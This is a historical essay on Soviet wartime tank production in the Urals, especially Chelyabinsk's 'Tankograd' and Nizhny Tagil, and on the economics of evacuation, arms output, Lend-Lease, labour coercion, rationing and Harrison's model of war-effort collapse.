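When the first trains from Leningrad and Kharkov reached Chelyabinsk, the tractor factory there was already building tanks. In June 1940 the government had ordered it to learn to make the KV, a heavy tank from the Kirov works in Leningrad. According to Novikov's *Tankograd*, a study based on the Chelyabinsk archives, the factory assembled its first KV on 31 December 1940 and had finished only five by April 1941. It built 25 in the first half of 1941, which made little difference to the army, but the factory had drawings and some practice when the war began.

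A few days after the invasion, Malyshev, the tank commissar, flew to the Urals to look for a second centre of production. The government then stopped work on a new steelworks at Chelyabinsk and sent its builders and equipment to the tractor factory to put up a tank shop.

Malyshev had first wanted to send the Kirov works to the railway-car plant at Nizhny Tagil, which had foundries, a forge and room for assembly. Officials reviewing the idea in July objected that it would end production at the country's main wagon plant just when the evacuation needed every wagon. Aircraft factories had also moved into two of the plant's buildings. Novikov thinks these objections led to the choice of Chelyabinsk. Ermolov says the plan changed because the Kharkov tank works needed the Nizhny Tagil site in September. His explanation seems stronger, because the GKO would hardly have given the site to another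 tank factory if wagons had been its main concern.

### Three factories in one

On 12 September 1941 the GKO assigned the Kirov works' tank production and Kharkov's diesel-engine plant to Chelyabinsk. The first engine-plant train left Kharkov on 18 September and the last about a month later. By November the engine builders were assembling engines again, according to a celebratory article that the Chelyabinsk historian Shmakova wrote for the fortieth anniversary of the Soviet victory. On 6 October Malyshev renamed the tractor factory the Kirov plant. Its nickname, Tankograd ("Tank City"), first appeared in print in Izvestia the following May.

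The three workforces were used to different methods. The tractor factory ran production lines, while the workers from Leningrad had made a wide range of products, sometimes one at a time. The engine builders from Kharkov became a separate department and kept their own machines, methods and managers. The managers adopted mass production in the rest of the plant.

The combined plant needed much more floor space than the tractor factory had. By early 1942 builders had finished an assembly shop of 12,000 square metres, two machine shops totalling 30,600 and an engine building of 9,000. Shmakova counts 17 new shops in all, with about 100,000 square metres. Production began before the shops were finished. Isaak Zaltsman, the director who came from Leningrad, had machine tools set up in them, sometimes without concrete underneath. One shop manager recalled that the frosts came before the roofs were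 on, and that workers lit fires under the tank hulls because the armour was too cold to touch. A photograph in Samuelson's paper for the Stockholm School of Economics shows evacuated machines standing in the open before anyone had built the walls.

Heavy machines took longer to install because they needed foundations. The plant could not forge engine crankshafts without a 15-ton hammer. Shmakova reports that crews installed the hammer in 30 days without stopping work in the shop around it.

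Harrison retells an even faster case from the memoirs of Vasily Emel'ianov, a manager whom Stalin sent to Chelyabinsk that autumn. A plant making tank hulls there could not stamp some turret parts until it had a press. Emel'ianov pointed out that getting one running would take four to six months in peacetime. A colleague suggested bringing in camp beds and food so that work could continue without stopping. The managers agreed on a target of 17 days, and the press was running within two weeks.

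Both the peacetime estimate and the result come from Emel'ianov, who had good reason to remember the job as a triumph. Workers had also laid the concrete foundations before the two weeks began. Crews working round the clock could still plausibly have installed such machines in weeks, since most of a peacetime schedule goes to things other than work on the machine itself. But neither his story nor Shmakova's is good evidence of how long a typical installation took.

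The tank figures are firmer, as Novikov and Ermolov both arrive at 514 tanks for 1941, about 416 of them in the last three months. Much of this output probably came from the tractor factory's own shops and people, because the evacuated equipment was still arriving. The hulls came from Uralmash, a heavy-engineering works in Sverdlovsk. In September Stalin telegraphed its director, threatening to treat the managers as criminals if they did not deliver the hulls on time.

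### Finding the workers

By the start of 1942 the plant had a greater shortage of workers than of buildings. It had 27,321 workers on 1 January and needed 40,000. Novikov finds that the shortage held back output even though managers had lengthened the working day to 11 hours.

Of the about 24,000 people who joined the plant and whose origins Shmakova gives, some 8,000 came from the Kirov works, 3,000 from Kharkov, 2,000 from Stalingrad and 1,000 from Moscow. The other 10,000 were local people whom the regional authorities transferred from other industries. Most newcomers learned a trade in short courses or at the machine from a worker who knew it. More than 19,000 people qualified in 1942. By the end of that year, about a fifth of the workforce was under 18.

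Estimates of the plant's later workforce vary. Baltic Worlds' *From tractor manufacturing city to armorer's workshop* (2008), a review of Samuelson's book on Chelyabinsk, says it grew to 50,000 during the war. WW2DB's *Chelyabinsk Tractor Plant file photo*, a popular web page, gives 60,000 by 1944. Either figure would be about double the number at the start of 1942.

### From heavy tanks to the T-34

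In the summer of 1942 the German advance on Stalingrad threatened one of the main producers of the T-34, the medium tank designed at Kharkov. The government ordered three more plants to start building it, at Chelyabinsk, Omsk and Sverdlovsk. Tank production at Stalingrad stopped in September. Molotov had called for duplicate plants of this kind in 1939, but the government arranged these only when it was about to lose the Stalingrad plant.

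Chelyabinsk received the drawings on 20 July. Within four days, by Shmakova's account, every shop had a list of the parts it was to make. The plant had to install 1,200 machines, move up to 700 others and produce several thousand kinds of dies, patterns and tools while still building KVs. It finished its first T-34 on 22 August, after 33 days, and had built 30 by the end of the month.

Shmakova quotes Zaltsman telling his staff that such a change was "considered technically impossible". History of War's *T-34 Medium Tank Production* makes the change seem less extraordinary, since Chelyabinsk had been making T-34 components since the end of 1941. The plant was also already making diesel engines. It only had to learn to make the rest of the tank, but that was still a lot to do in a month.

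### The merger at Nizhny Tagil

Kharkov's tank factory, Plant No. 183, moved to a railway-car plant at Nizhny Tagil that had never built a tank but had its own steelmaking and large halls that were still empty. The first of 43 trains left Kharkov on 17 September 1941 and the last on 19 October. On 8 December, 50 days after the last train left, the Nizhny Tagil plant had 25 finished T-34s.

Harrison mentions a similar interval, seven weeks, but for Kharkov's tractor factory. He probably means Plant No. 183, because the planners had split the tractor factory's machinery among five other plants.

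Workers had assembled the 25 tanks from parts brought from Kharkov, and the plant could not yet build tanks from scratch. Ermolov suspects that the director, Yuri Maksarev, was in such a hurry to unload machines and report them as working that nobody had properly planned where to put them. Maksarev was also short of experienced people, because most of Kharkov's workers and more than half of its engineers and technicians had not come. About 3,500 of the 8,758 people who arrived that winter came from at least seven other places, and in spring some staff left after their dugouts flooded.

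Production went so badly in early 1942 that Maksarev lost his post in February. Zaltsman replaced him for a few months, and in March the plant built more tanks than it had in any month at Kharkov. Ermolov credits Zaltsman's energetic measures, which surely helped. But by then the machines had been in place for several months and the new workers had had some practice, so output would probably have risen under Maksarev too.

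### Why large hosts helped

| Evacuated plant | New site | Starting point | First product | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharkov diesel-engine plant | Chelyabinsk tractor factory | Last train, about 18 October 1941 | Engines, by November 1941 | A few weeks |
| Kharkov tank works (No. 183) | Nizhny Tagil railway-car plant | Last train, 19 October 1941 | 25 T-34s on 8 December 1941 | 50 days |
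| Three Moscow light-tank plants | Two smaller factories in Sverdlovsk | Final order to leave, 19 October 1941 | One light tank on 15 December 1941 | 57 days |
| Leningrad tank plant No. 174 | Chkalov, then Omsk | Order to leave for Chkalov, 11 September 1941 | T-34s in June 1942 | About nine months |

The first-product dates are a poor measure of the quality of the new site. The Moscow plants were almost as quick as Plant No. 183, even though their time is counted from the order to leave rather than from the last train. Like No. 183, they had brought parts with them. The difference between the sites appeared when the parts ran out and output had to grow.

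In Sverdlovsk, the merged Moscow plants, which kept the name Plant No. 37, had to build new shops in a hurry and used wood. According to a factory report of February 1942, quoted in Tank Archives' *T-60 from Sverdlovsk* (2018), foundations cracked under the machines, and wooden floors laid on frozen ground bent under their weight. Dozens of vehicles stood outside for lack of room. The builders had missed five deadlines and were promising to meet a sixth. The plant built 1,033 light tanks before the GKO merged it into Uralmash, a large works, in July 1942.

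Plant No. 174 fared worse. It had to leave Leningrad after the Germans had cut the railway, and it went first to a locomotive repair works at Chkalov, now Orenburg. In March 1942, before it had finished unloading, the GKO sent it on to Omsk, in Siberia, to merge with another factory. It was supposed to reach 250 tanks a month by the end of the year, but in December it built 110. The siege and the second move probably hurt its output more than the choice of host did.

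Evacuees who moved into a big factory could use its power supply, foundries, housing and even its farms from the first day. They only had to add what it lacked, such as specialized machine tools and people who knew how to build tanks. On an empty site, everything would have had to be in place before production could start, and a single missing item could have delayed the rest. A lack of workers caused this kind of delay at the evacuated factories that were still idle at the end of 1942.

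By March 1942 all the main tank plants were producing more than they had at their old sites. Ermolov says this was mainly because the host factories had capacity of their own and engineers had reorganized production. So recovery was fast partly because the host factories gave up other work. From November 1941 the Chelyabinsk plant built only tanks, and farms had to do without its tractors. But Ermolov judges that without the evacuated machines and staff, the east would have built far fewer tanks, and worse ones.

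The method also worked on a much larger scale. Samuelson reports that archivists have now identified 329 enterprises, or parts of them, that restarted in the Chelyabinsk region, many more than historians had thought. Most must have moved into existing factories, since the region could not have built hundreds of new ones in a winter. Samuelson considers it still an open question how much of this was planned and how much was improvised.

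### Was Chelyabinsk the main tank factory?

Chelyabinsk was the fourth-largest producer of the T-34 by History of War's figures, although the name Tankograd has helped spread the belief that it was the main one. Nizhny Tagil built 28,952, nearly half of all those the site lists. The Sormovo works at Gorky built 12,604 and Omsk built 5,867. Chelyabinsk built 5,094 before it stopped making them in March 1944.

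Chelyabinsk was more important for other vehicles, including the KV, its successor the IS, and self-propelled guns. The usual totals for the war, repeated in popular sources such as WW2DB, are about 18,000 armoured vehicles and 48,500 tank diesel engines. The first figure is plausible because it fits Ermolov's ranking of Chelyabinsk as second among Soviet tank plants, behind Nizhny Tagil.

It also fits the national total of about 100,000 tanks and self-propelled guns given in the review of Samuelson's book, which would make Chelyabinsk's share a little under a fifth. The same review says that "the bulk" of Soviet tank production took place in and around Chelyabinsk. That can't be true of the city alone, and adding Nizhny Tagil, more than 300 km to the north, brings the total only to about 47,000, or just under half.

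The engine figure is harder to check because we have less to compare it with. If it is right, the plant made more than two and a half engines for every vehicle it built, so most of the engines must have gone to other tank factories or served as replacements.

### New bottlenecks in the Urals

Those spare engines show how much other factories came to depend on Chelyabinsk. The danger of such dependence had been clear at Gorky in 1941, while Kharkov's engine plant was being relocated. Diesels were so scarce that all but five of the 161 T-34s Gorky built that year had petrol engines.

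A shortage of tracks caused even more trouble. Plant No. 37 in Sverdlovsk relied on Nizhny Tagil for track links, but Nizhny Tagil could not cast enough for its own T-34s, 40 of which stood without tracks at the end of May 1942. Plant No. 37 built 280 tanks that month, all without tracks. It shipped its last 44 tanks in February 1943, seven months after it stopped building them.

The obvious remedy was for each plant to make more of its own parts. Plant No. 37 began casting tracks in July 1942, just before it stopped making light tanks. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, Chelyabinsk could make nearly everything in a tank except the gun, though in 1941 its hulls came from Sverdlovsk. As the site rightly explains, making components in the same place as the tank gave up some economies of scale but reduced the load on the railways.

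However, it also put more of the industry in a few places. Shmakova reports that in 1942 Ural factories built every Soviet heavy tank and over 60% of the T-34s. Designers gathered there too. Tank Archives' *Experiments in Tankograd* (2020) translates a February 1942 letter asking Malyshev for an experimental centre at Chelyabinsk because the tank and engine designers were already in the Urals. After the war, the CIA's *The Tank and Assault Gun Industry of the USSR* (1953) described production as still "highly centralized", with six plant complexes, three of them in the Urals.

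Evacuation had therefore concentrated tank production instead of dispersing it. An attacker who could reach the Urals would have found fewer and more valuable targets there than in the west a year earlier, and would have known where they were. The tractor factory was safe only because German bombers could not reach it. On 28 August 1941 a deputy commissar warned its director that the German air staff had listed it for bombing, with a map, photographs and a description.

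## Soviet arms output from late 1941 to 1943

Soviet ammunition output almost tripled between the first and third quarters of 1941. Arms production then fell in the autumn, when many factories were in transit, and aircraft output dropped by more than half in the fourth quarter. The recovery was quick. On Harrison's figures, total war production was within 5% of its wartime peak by the last quarter of 1942, about eighteen months before Germany's began to level off.

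That speed was not unusual for a great power at war. Harrison fitted S-shaped growth curves to the arms output of Britain in both world wars and of the United States and the Soviet Union in the second, and all four curves rose at fairly similar rates. Only Germany's was much slower. The Soviet Union differed from the others in expanding production while it was losing territory and moving its factories.

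### Weapons, steel and coal

The table below uses two measures of arms output, both with 1940 as 100. The figures for 1941 and 1942 come from the official Soviet index. The last column shows output in the peak year of the war, usually 1943 or 1944, based on weapon counts in Harrison (1996), *Appendices to chapter 4*.

| 1940 = 100 | 1941, official index | 1942, official index | Best year, by number built |
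|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 126 | 178 | about 400 (combat aircraft) |
| Tanks | 112 | 184 | 800 to 1,000 |
| Guns and small arms | 145 | 191 | 800 to 1,000 (guns) |
| Ammunition | 152 | 218 | about 400 (shells) |

By 1943 the official index had reached 223 for aircraft and 234 for tanks, still far below the counts. Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, explains that improved weapons entered production at much lower prices than older ones, so an index based on prices missed much of the growth. Counting weapons exaggerates growth when production shifts to smaller ones, since a light tank counts as much as a heavy one. Harrison (1989), in *The Volume Of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937-1944*, avoided both problems by weighting each weapon by its price in a fixed year. He found that total arms output peaked in 1944 at about four times the 1940 level, compared with two and a half times in the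 official index.

The next table compares the arms industry with the rest of the economy. All but the last three rows show value added (output minus the materials and services used to make it), calculated from Harrison's estimates at 1937 costs.

| 1940 = 100 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence industry | 160 | 369 | 455 | 350 |
| Civilian industry | 88 | 40 | 43 | 55 |
| Agriculture | 63 | 39 | 44 | 68 |
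| Transport and communications | 92 | 53 | 61 | 77 |
| Construction | 65 | 30 | 32 | 42 |
| Whole economy | 86 | 66 | 73 | 82 |
| Steel (tons) | – | – | – | 67 |
| Coal (tons) | – | – | – | 90 |
| Electricity (kWh) | – | – | – | 89 |

The steel, coal and electricity figures come from *Soviet Industrial Output* (2000), a table which is based on official yearbooks and has no figures for 1941 to 1944. Output must have been much lower in 1942 than in 1945, when the government again controlled all its pre-war territory. Harrison writes that steel and fuel output fell as much as consumer goods output did.

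According to Harrison's *The USSR and Total War* (2005), Soviet GDP fell from $417 billion in 1940 to $359 billion in 1941 and $274 billion in 1942, then rose to $305 billion in 1943 (all in 1990 dollars). In 1942 the German economy was about 50 percent larger than the Soviet economy. Yet that year the Red Army received combat aircraft at twice the German rate and most kinds of ground weapons at three or four times the German rate.

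One economist, Harrison, produced nearly all these estimates. He used more than 250 series for individual products and wartime archives, and his estimates are much better than the official totals. But his books and papers share the same data, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

### How arms output grew in a shrinking economy

The Soviet defence industry produced only about 4% of national output in 1940, so diverting a modest share of the labour, power and machinery in civilian use could increase its output several times over. The government took far more than that, along with food and building materials, from an economy that had lost much of its farmland and heavy industry to the Germans.

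By 1942 the war was using 61% of national output, up from 17% in 1940, including the pay, food and fuel of the armed forces as well as their weapons. The percentage depends heavily on the prices used, because weapons became cheaper during the war while food became far more expensive. Soviet officials calculated that defence took 57% of output in 1942 at pre-war prices, but only 38% at the prices of the time. The higher figure better shows how much production had shifted to the war, since the lower one also reflects the increased cost of keeping civilians alive and working.

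By Harrison's figures, the country had about 210 billion rubles' worth of goods and services for everything except defence in 1940. In 1942 it had about 73 billion, roughly a third as much, even with foreign aid. Gross investment was zero that year because the country used up stocks of goods worth as much as everything it built and installed.

The factories could make more weapons while the supply of materials was falling partly because they ran down stocks. An official report recorded that at the end of 1941 the output of ball bearings, cable and rolled non-ferrous metal had almost stopped, and railway traffic soon fell to about a third of its pre-war level. The tank industry could not grow for long under those conditions, but it could grow for some months by using reserves and taking materials that would otherwise have gone to civilian customers. It also used less material in each weapon.

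The supply of metal, parts and power limited arms production, and Harrison describes a constant threat that production lines would stop for lack of them. Output per worker also fell between 1940 and 1942, by 18% in civilian industry and by more than half in construction, so each ton of steel or new workshop required more people who could otherwise have made weapons or served in the army.

### What evacuation contributed

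Five things helped arms output recover: evacuated plants, factories already in the east, converted civilian factories, longer production runs of fewer models, and plants that never moved. The national figures don't separate their contributions but give some idea of their importance.

Higher output per worker contributed more to the growth in arms output than the larger workforce did. Between 1940 and 1942, the defence industry's workforce grew by half, from 1.8 million to 2.7 million people, while value added per worker rose to 2.3 times its earlier level. If output per worker had stayed the same, the larger workforce would have produced about 16 billion rubles' worth in 1942, roughly the same as in 1941, instead of nearly 39 billion.

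Much of this improvement probably came from making a few standard weapons in long runs, which the pre-war move to mass production had prepared the factories to do. In long runs, workers get faster by repeating the same job, and plants lose less time to changing tools. Harrison's index of weapon prices, with 1940 as 100, fell to 85 in 1941, 66 in 1942 and 61 in 1943. Officials set these prices but kept adjusting them to follow costs, and the hours needed to build typical aircraft, tanks and guns also fell. Most of the saving came by the end of 1942, while many factories were still settling into new sites.

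Part of the gain may have been a recovery from a bad start. Output per hour across Soviet industry fell by 20% between 1939 and 1941, so many plants could have improved just by getting back to their earlier performance. The figures for the number of defence workers are also less reliable than they look, because Soviet statistics did not report them directly and Harrison estimated them partly from weapon prices and costs. His productivity figures are therefore not a fully independent check on the fall in costs, though official employment totals show a similar trend.

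The timing also limits how much evacuation can explain. The defence industry produced 60% more in 1941 than in 1940, but the evacuated plants had hardly begun to produce at their new sites by December. Most of the increase must have come from factories still at their original sites, with longer hours, reserves of materials and help from civilian suppliers. Some never moved, including the Sormovo works at Gorky, which built about a fifth of all T-34s during the war.

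Evacuation contributed more to tanks than to most other products, but its share can't be isolated even for tanks. After the mergers, T-34 production at Nizhny Tagil relied on a combination of evacuation, existing eastern industry and conversion.

Assigning each cause a percentage would therefore be misleading, because the causes multiplied one another's effects. A lathe from Kharkov produced more in a plant that had its own steel and used the lathe to make the same part every day. The lathe might have stood idle in the snow if there had been no plant to house it, and the plant might have been unable to make the part without it.

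It seems that evacuation prevented a large loss of capacity, and that longer production runs and resources diverted to arms production then produced most of the growth. The evacuation moved perhaps an eighth of the country's industrial assets at most, and not all of them were used to make weapons. Even if every machine had arrived safely and worked as before, the move would only have restored output to its old level, so it cannot by itself explain why arms output multiplied.

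### Lend-Lease

Evacuated factories could not make up for everything the country lacked. The United States supplied some of it through Lend-Lease, its programme for providing allies with goods and weapons, and Britain also sent aid. President Roosevelt decided early on not to ask the Soviet Union for payment, so the American supplies were neither loaned nor leased, despite the programme's name.

The aid arrived too late to contribute much to Soviet survival in 1941, when net imports were about 0.1% of national output. They rose to 5% in 1942 and to 10% in 1943 and 1944.

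The Red Army fought mostly with Soviet weapons, although the United States delivered about 14,800 aircraft and 7,100 tanks by the usual count. The army depended more on imported vehicles, communications equipment, fuel and food than on imported weapons. The United States sent large numbers of radios and field telephones, along with a million miles of telephone cable. It also sent metals and industrial equipment, which helped Soviet factories make weapons.

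Aid worth a tenth of national output was a significant contribution because the war was already taking most of the rest. In 1943 the Soviet Union had about 91 billion rubles' worth of goods and services for purposes other than defence. Without the aid, only 72 billion would have remained if the army had still received the same supplies. On that assumption, aid increased what was left for civilians, investment and the rest of government by more than a quarter. However, without aid the government would probably have cut military supplies too.

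The percentages may also understate the value of the most useful goods, because they measure aid by its cost. A radio is worth much more than its cost to an army that can't get one any other way. The same was probably true of some metals and machines whose shortage limited Soviet industrial output.

Whether the Soviet Union would have survived without Lend-Lease is still disputed. Nikita Khrushchev, who succeeded Stalin, recalled him saying several times that Soviet losses had been so heavy that the country would have lost the war without Allied aid. Khrushchev later turned against Stalin, so his memoirs are not a neutral source. But Stalin had little reason to flatter the Americans in private, and the remark fits the economic figures.

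Harrison is more cautious. He argues that aid moved the economy away from collapse, but that nobody can measure how close to collapse it was. He also points out that the results of aid of around 5% of GDP have varied widely among African countries, depending on local institutions and infrastructure. Lend-Lease would have been useless to a country that could not distribute and use it.

The importance of Allied aid to the Soviet Union probably depended on the year. The Soviet Union stopped the Germans outside Moscow in 1941 with very little help. In 1942 the aid was still modest, but the economy had so little to spare that losing even 5% might have mattered a great deal. The case for the aid's importance is strongest for 1943 and 1944, when the army was advancing and the aid had doubled as a share of output. Harrison considers it a necessary condition for the counteroffensive of 1943. Without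 it the Soviet Union might still have avoided defeat, but its advance would almost certainly have been slower, with more deaths.

### How close the economy came to collapse

Harrison believes that at the midpoint of the war, around the end of 1942, the Soviet war effort was "surely unsustainable beyond a few more months". To avoid shrinking, an army needs at least enough supplies to replace its losses. The civilian economy needs at least enough to keep people alive and to repair or replace worn-out machines, buildings and railways. He suggests that in 1942 the Soviet Union could not produce enough for both. The government kept expanding the army, so the population and the stock of productive equipment shrank.

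He calls this picture a conjecture and gives no precise figure for either minimum. But there is good evidence that the civilian side was falling short. Wear and tear came to about 12 billion rubles in 1942, or 7% of national output, and new investment did not cover it. Stocks of goods fell sharply, and there was too little food and fuel to keep everyone alive.

These shortages would have become critical at different speeds. An economy can neglect most of its machines and buildings for a year or two before production stops, so a lack of investment alone would not have ended the war effort in a few months. Stocks of metal, fuel and food can run out much sooner. If they had, arms factories would have closed even with all their machines working, and their workers might have begun to put their own survival before the war effort, as many Russians did in the First World War.

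The claim of "a few more months" is therefore plausible, but it is a judgement that the figures cannot confirm. Most of the figures are annual, so they do not show whether civilian output was still falling at the end of 1942 or had begun to recover. Arms output was close to its peak by then, but that is weak evidence against the claim, because the factories could have reached the peak by using up their last reserves.

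Harrison writes that victory at Stalingrad in the winter of 1942–43, victory at Kursk and Orel the following summer, and the growing flow of aid relieved the pressure. If the economy had only a few months left, Kursk came too late to save it, and Stalingrad and the aid must have mattered more. While the army was retreating, the government could do little more than take emergency measures for coal mines, power stations and farms. After Stalingrad it could give them more. In *Soviet National Accounting for World War II*, Harrison adds that coordination of the economy improved in 1943, though elsewhere he treats better planning as more a result of the recovery than a cause.

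The resources available to the country grew by about 30 billion rubles between 1942 and 1943, with about 19 billion coming from the recovery of Soviet production and 11 billion from additional aid. Defence took 12 billion of the increase, leaving 18 billion for everything else. The war still used 61% of national output, but if all the aid is counted as paying for defence, the share that the Soviet economy itself had to provide fell from 56% to 51%.

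Households did not benefit from the improvement at first. Much of the extra output went into replacing machines and rebuilding stocks, and household consumption per worker reached its lowest point of the war in 1943, at perhaps three fifths of the 1940 level.

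## Labour, food and coercion behind Soviet output

About 43 million people worked on the Soviet home front in 1942, down from 82 million in 1940. Most of the others were behind German lines or in the army. The government staffed the factories in the east with people from villages, schools and less urgent industries, usually without giving them a choice.

The historians Wendy Goldman and Donald Filtzer used five Moscow archives to write a detailed history of this system. In *Life and Death on Stalin's Home Front*, Goldman (2021) claims that no state had ever controlled labour so strictly, in peace or war, but that many workers did not fear the penalties for breaking the rules. Both can be true, because the government was much better at sending people to factories than at keeping them there.

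### Conscripting the workforce

A decree of June 1940 had already made it a crime to leave a job without permission or to miss work, which included arriving more than 20 minutes late. Four days after the German invasion, employers gained the power to demand three hours of overtime a day and cancel holidays, according to Barnes's study of wartime forced labour, *All for the Front, All for Victory!*

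In February 1942 the government made all able-bodied people in the towns liable for work in factories or on building sites. The law covered men aged 16 to 55 and women aged 16 to 45, later 50. Sokolov, in *Forced Labor in Soviet Industry*, credits it with bringing about 12 million women and young people into factories and other enterprises. Goldman and Filtzer count about 15 million people mobilised on the home front during the war.

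These totals cannot be counts of people working at any one time, because all Soviet industry employed only 8.7 million people in 1942. Many of those mobilised must have worked outside industry, and others never arrived or soon left. Haynes, reviewing Goldman and Filtzer's book, repeats an estimate they quote that in 1943 the economy received only a little over half the people mobilised for it.

Vocational schools also supplied workers, who owed the state four years' work after graduating. Some 2.1 million young people were liable to call-up through these schools, including about 826,000 in 1941 and 771,000 in 1943. The number fell to about 50,000 in 1944. Goldman writes that the supply of labour was exhausted by then.

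In the Urals, the industrial workforce grew from 956,000 in 1940 to 1.5 million in 1945. Mamyachenkov, Anisimov and Shvedov (2021), in *Great Patriotic War and Labor Resources of Urals Industry*, estimate that the Sverdlovsk and Chelyabinsk regions each took in at least 200,000 evacuated workers. They infer this largely from the growth of the workforce, but many of the new workers were local. The rural population of the Sverdlovsk region fell by an eighth between 1941 and 1945, partly because villagers left for the factories and the army.

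### The decree against leaving war industry

On 26 December 1941 the government made leaving an arms plant without permission "desertion". Military tribunals tried these cases and could impose five to eight years' imprisonment. The older decree still covered other workplaces and lesser offences. Absence usually cost a worker a quarter of his pay for up to six months, while quitting meant two to four months in prison. Sokolov gives the number of convictions, rounded here to the nearest thousand:

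| Thousands of convictions | Absence or lateness | Quitting (1940 decree) | Desertion (December 1941 decree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 1,458 | 311 | – |
| 1942 | 1,275 | 297 | 121 |
| 1943 | 962 | 160 | 383 |
| 1944 | 893 | 168 | 321 |
| 1945 | 942 | 117 | 93 |

Goldman and Filtzer put all such convictions from 1940 to 1945 at 9.8 million, which Haynes equates to a third of the urban labour force. The share of workers convicted was smaller, because courts convicted some of them two or three times.

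Many of the desertion sentences were not carried out. Using Siberian archives, Papkov finds in *Strafjustiz an der Arbeitsfront in der UdSSR in den Jahren 1941–1945* that the share of deserters whom tribunals convicted in their absence rose to between 70 and 90%. The police brought back only 4 or 5% of them. In the first eight months of 1943, police in the Novosibirsk region checked more than 542,000 people and searched forests, huts and riverbanks. They caught 8,133 deserters, but the number still wanted rose to 31,601.

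Other employers often hid the fugitives because they needed workers too. *Stalinist Labour Coercion during World War II* (Kragh, 2011) lists four limits on enforcement: this collusion, the cost of searching, overloaded authorities and convictions in absentia. Sokolov points out that many deserters were working, though not where the state had sent them. Their departure hurt the arms plants more than the economy as a whole.

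Poor conditions explain much of the desertion. At Combine No. 179, a huge ammunition works in Novosibirsk, 4,748 people left without permission in 1943, a fifth of the workforce. The following summer, thousands of its workers were living in wooden barracks, dugouts and tents, and another 1,664 slept in attics. Some young workers across the region had gone home to fetch warm clothes or see their families, without realising that this counted as desertion.

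In June 1944 the government abolished convictions in absentia for desertion and threatened to prosecute managers who sheltered deserters. In December it offered an amnesty to those who returned by mid-February 1945. Papkov reads these changes as an admission that mass prosecution had failed.

### Rations, canteens and gardens

The government promised set rations to wage earners and town dwellers. It gave more to people in heavy work and in defence plants, and gave supplements to children, nursing mothers and people already ill from starvation. Barnes reports that the highest category could provide four or five times as much food as the lowest.

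Goldman and Filtzer argue that these differences in rations mainly followed the body's need for energy. Alexopoulos (2018), reviewing their edited book *Hunger and War*, notes that top managers and skilled workers also received more. Physical need cannot explain a manager's larger ration, so the system must also have rewarded people whom the state considered important.

Workers ate many of their meals in factory canteens, which served 16 billion meals in 1943. Equipment was often as scarce as food. One factory at Chapaevsk, in the Volga region, had only 40 spoons for 1,400 workers. The government also encouraged farms run by factories, workers' gardens and markets where peasants sold food. This extra food kept many people alive, but a diet of potatoes and grain left them short of vitamins.

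*Hunger and War* (Hessler, 2016), another review of the same book, reports that almost nobody received the recommended number of calories from rations alone. Theft, spoilage and failed deliveries reduced the rations further. Long days of heavy work raised people's calorie needs, so a defence worker could eat more than an office worker and still starve sooner. The ration categories took no account of body size, which may help explain why men died at higher rates than women.

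Filtzer traced the results in regional death registers. In late 1941 and 1942, deaths rose most sharply among infants, and also rose among the old and the sick, as evacuation and hunger combined with measles and typhus. In a second phase, which peaked in 1943 and 1944, the main victims were men aged 30 to 59, who died of starvation, often together with tuberculosis. The two were then the main cause of excess deaths in every home-front region except Moscow, so the victims included workers in the Urals.

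By 1944 even male defence workers, the best-fed civilians, were beginning to die from starvation. The delay is understandable because adults can live for a time on body fat and muscle. The human toll of the 1942 arms output therefore kept rising after the military crisis had passed.

### Prisoners and deported Germans

Prisoners fared much worse. The Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps and penal settlements, held 2.3 million people in its camps and colonies when the war began and 1.2 million by July 1944. More than a million had gone to the Red Army, and others had been released early or had died. By the camps' own figures, which Barnes thinks are probably too low, one prisoner in four died in 1942 and just over one in five in 1943.

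The camps produced clothing, grenades and mines, and by 1944 they were hiring out more than 900,000 prisoners to other commissariats. But the head of the Gulag admitted in 1941 that a typical prisoner produced half as much as a free worker. Barnes calculates that prisoners made up about 3% of the civilian workforce from 1941 to 1943, while the Gulag produced 1.9% of national output. The 1.9% figure may understate what prisoners produced if the commissariats that hired them counted that output as their own.

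Samuelson, the historian of Chelyabinsk, also considers the Gulag's contribution small. The reviewer in Baltic Worlds objects that prisoners mined important metals in remote places where few free workers would go. This is a fair objection, because a small quantity of a scarce metal can keep many factories running. But the state could have tried to attract free workers with better food and housing, and it would have needed fewer of them than it did prisoners.

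The government also deported about two million people during the war because of their nationality, beginning with the Soviet Germans. It put many deportees into a "labour army" under guard or close supervision. About 10,000 Soviet Germans worked for a single Siberian coal company, Kuzbassugol. The government had divided families, which led many of these workers to flee. The company's head reported in 1944 that many of those who fled that year were mothers whose children had stayed behind or teenagers whose parents were working elsewhere.

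### Harrison's model of collapse

Hunger, theft and desertion were so widespread that Harrison asks why the Soviet war effort did not collapse in 1942, as Russia's had in the First World War. In his model, people serve either the country or themselves, depending on which benefits them more. He calls those who serve the country mice and those who serve themselves rats, and says that neither group is morally better. Rats steal food, dodge work or seize land and equipment.

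The reward for serving is a share in the benefits of defending the country. This reward falls as more people steal, because theft reduces output and makes defeat more likely. The first thieves do very well, but as others join them there is less to take and the risk of punishment rises. If so many people steal that defeat looks likely, stealing becomes more attractive again, because the police can no longer cope and people hope to keep what they have taken if the enemy wins.

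Harrison draws this as curves without numbers. The figures below are invented to show how it works:

| Share who steal | Reward for serving | Reward for stealing | Reward for serving after heavy losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 30% | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 80% | 2 | 6 | 0 |

When 10% of people steal, stealing and serving are equally rewarding. This outcome is stable, because if a few more people steal, serving becomes more rewarding and they go back to it. The rewards are equal again at 60%, but this is a tipping point. If slightly more people steal, stealing becomes more rewarding, others join in, and the war effort collapses. Collapse is the second stable outcome, because by then nobody gains by returning to duty alone.

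Military losses bring the first stable outcome and the tipping point closer together. With the rewards in the last column, they are at about 23% and 50%. If the reward for serving fell by another two points, the reward for stealing would be higher at every level, and collapse would be the only stable outcome. Punishment that took two points off the reward for stealing would offset that fall. In Harrison's view, the stable outcome and the tipping point were already close together in 1942.

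German policy helped Stalin because it offered Russians very little for changing sides. In 1941 and 1942 some collective farmers secretly agreed to divide up the fields before the Germans came, unaware that Hitler intended to make no concessions to Russian peasants. In the north Caucasus, the Germans did allow some collective farms to break up, which encouraged collaboration. The contrast supports the model, although people there may have had other grievances against Moscow.

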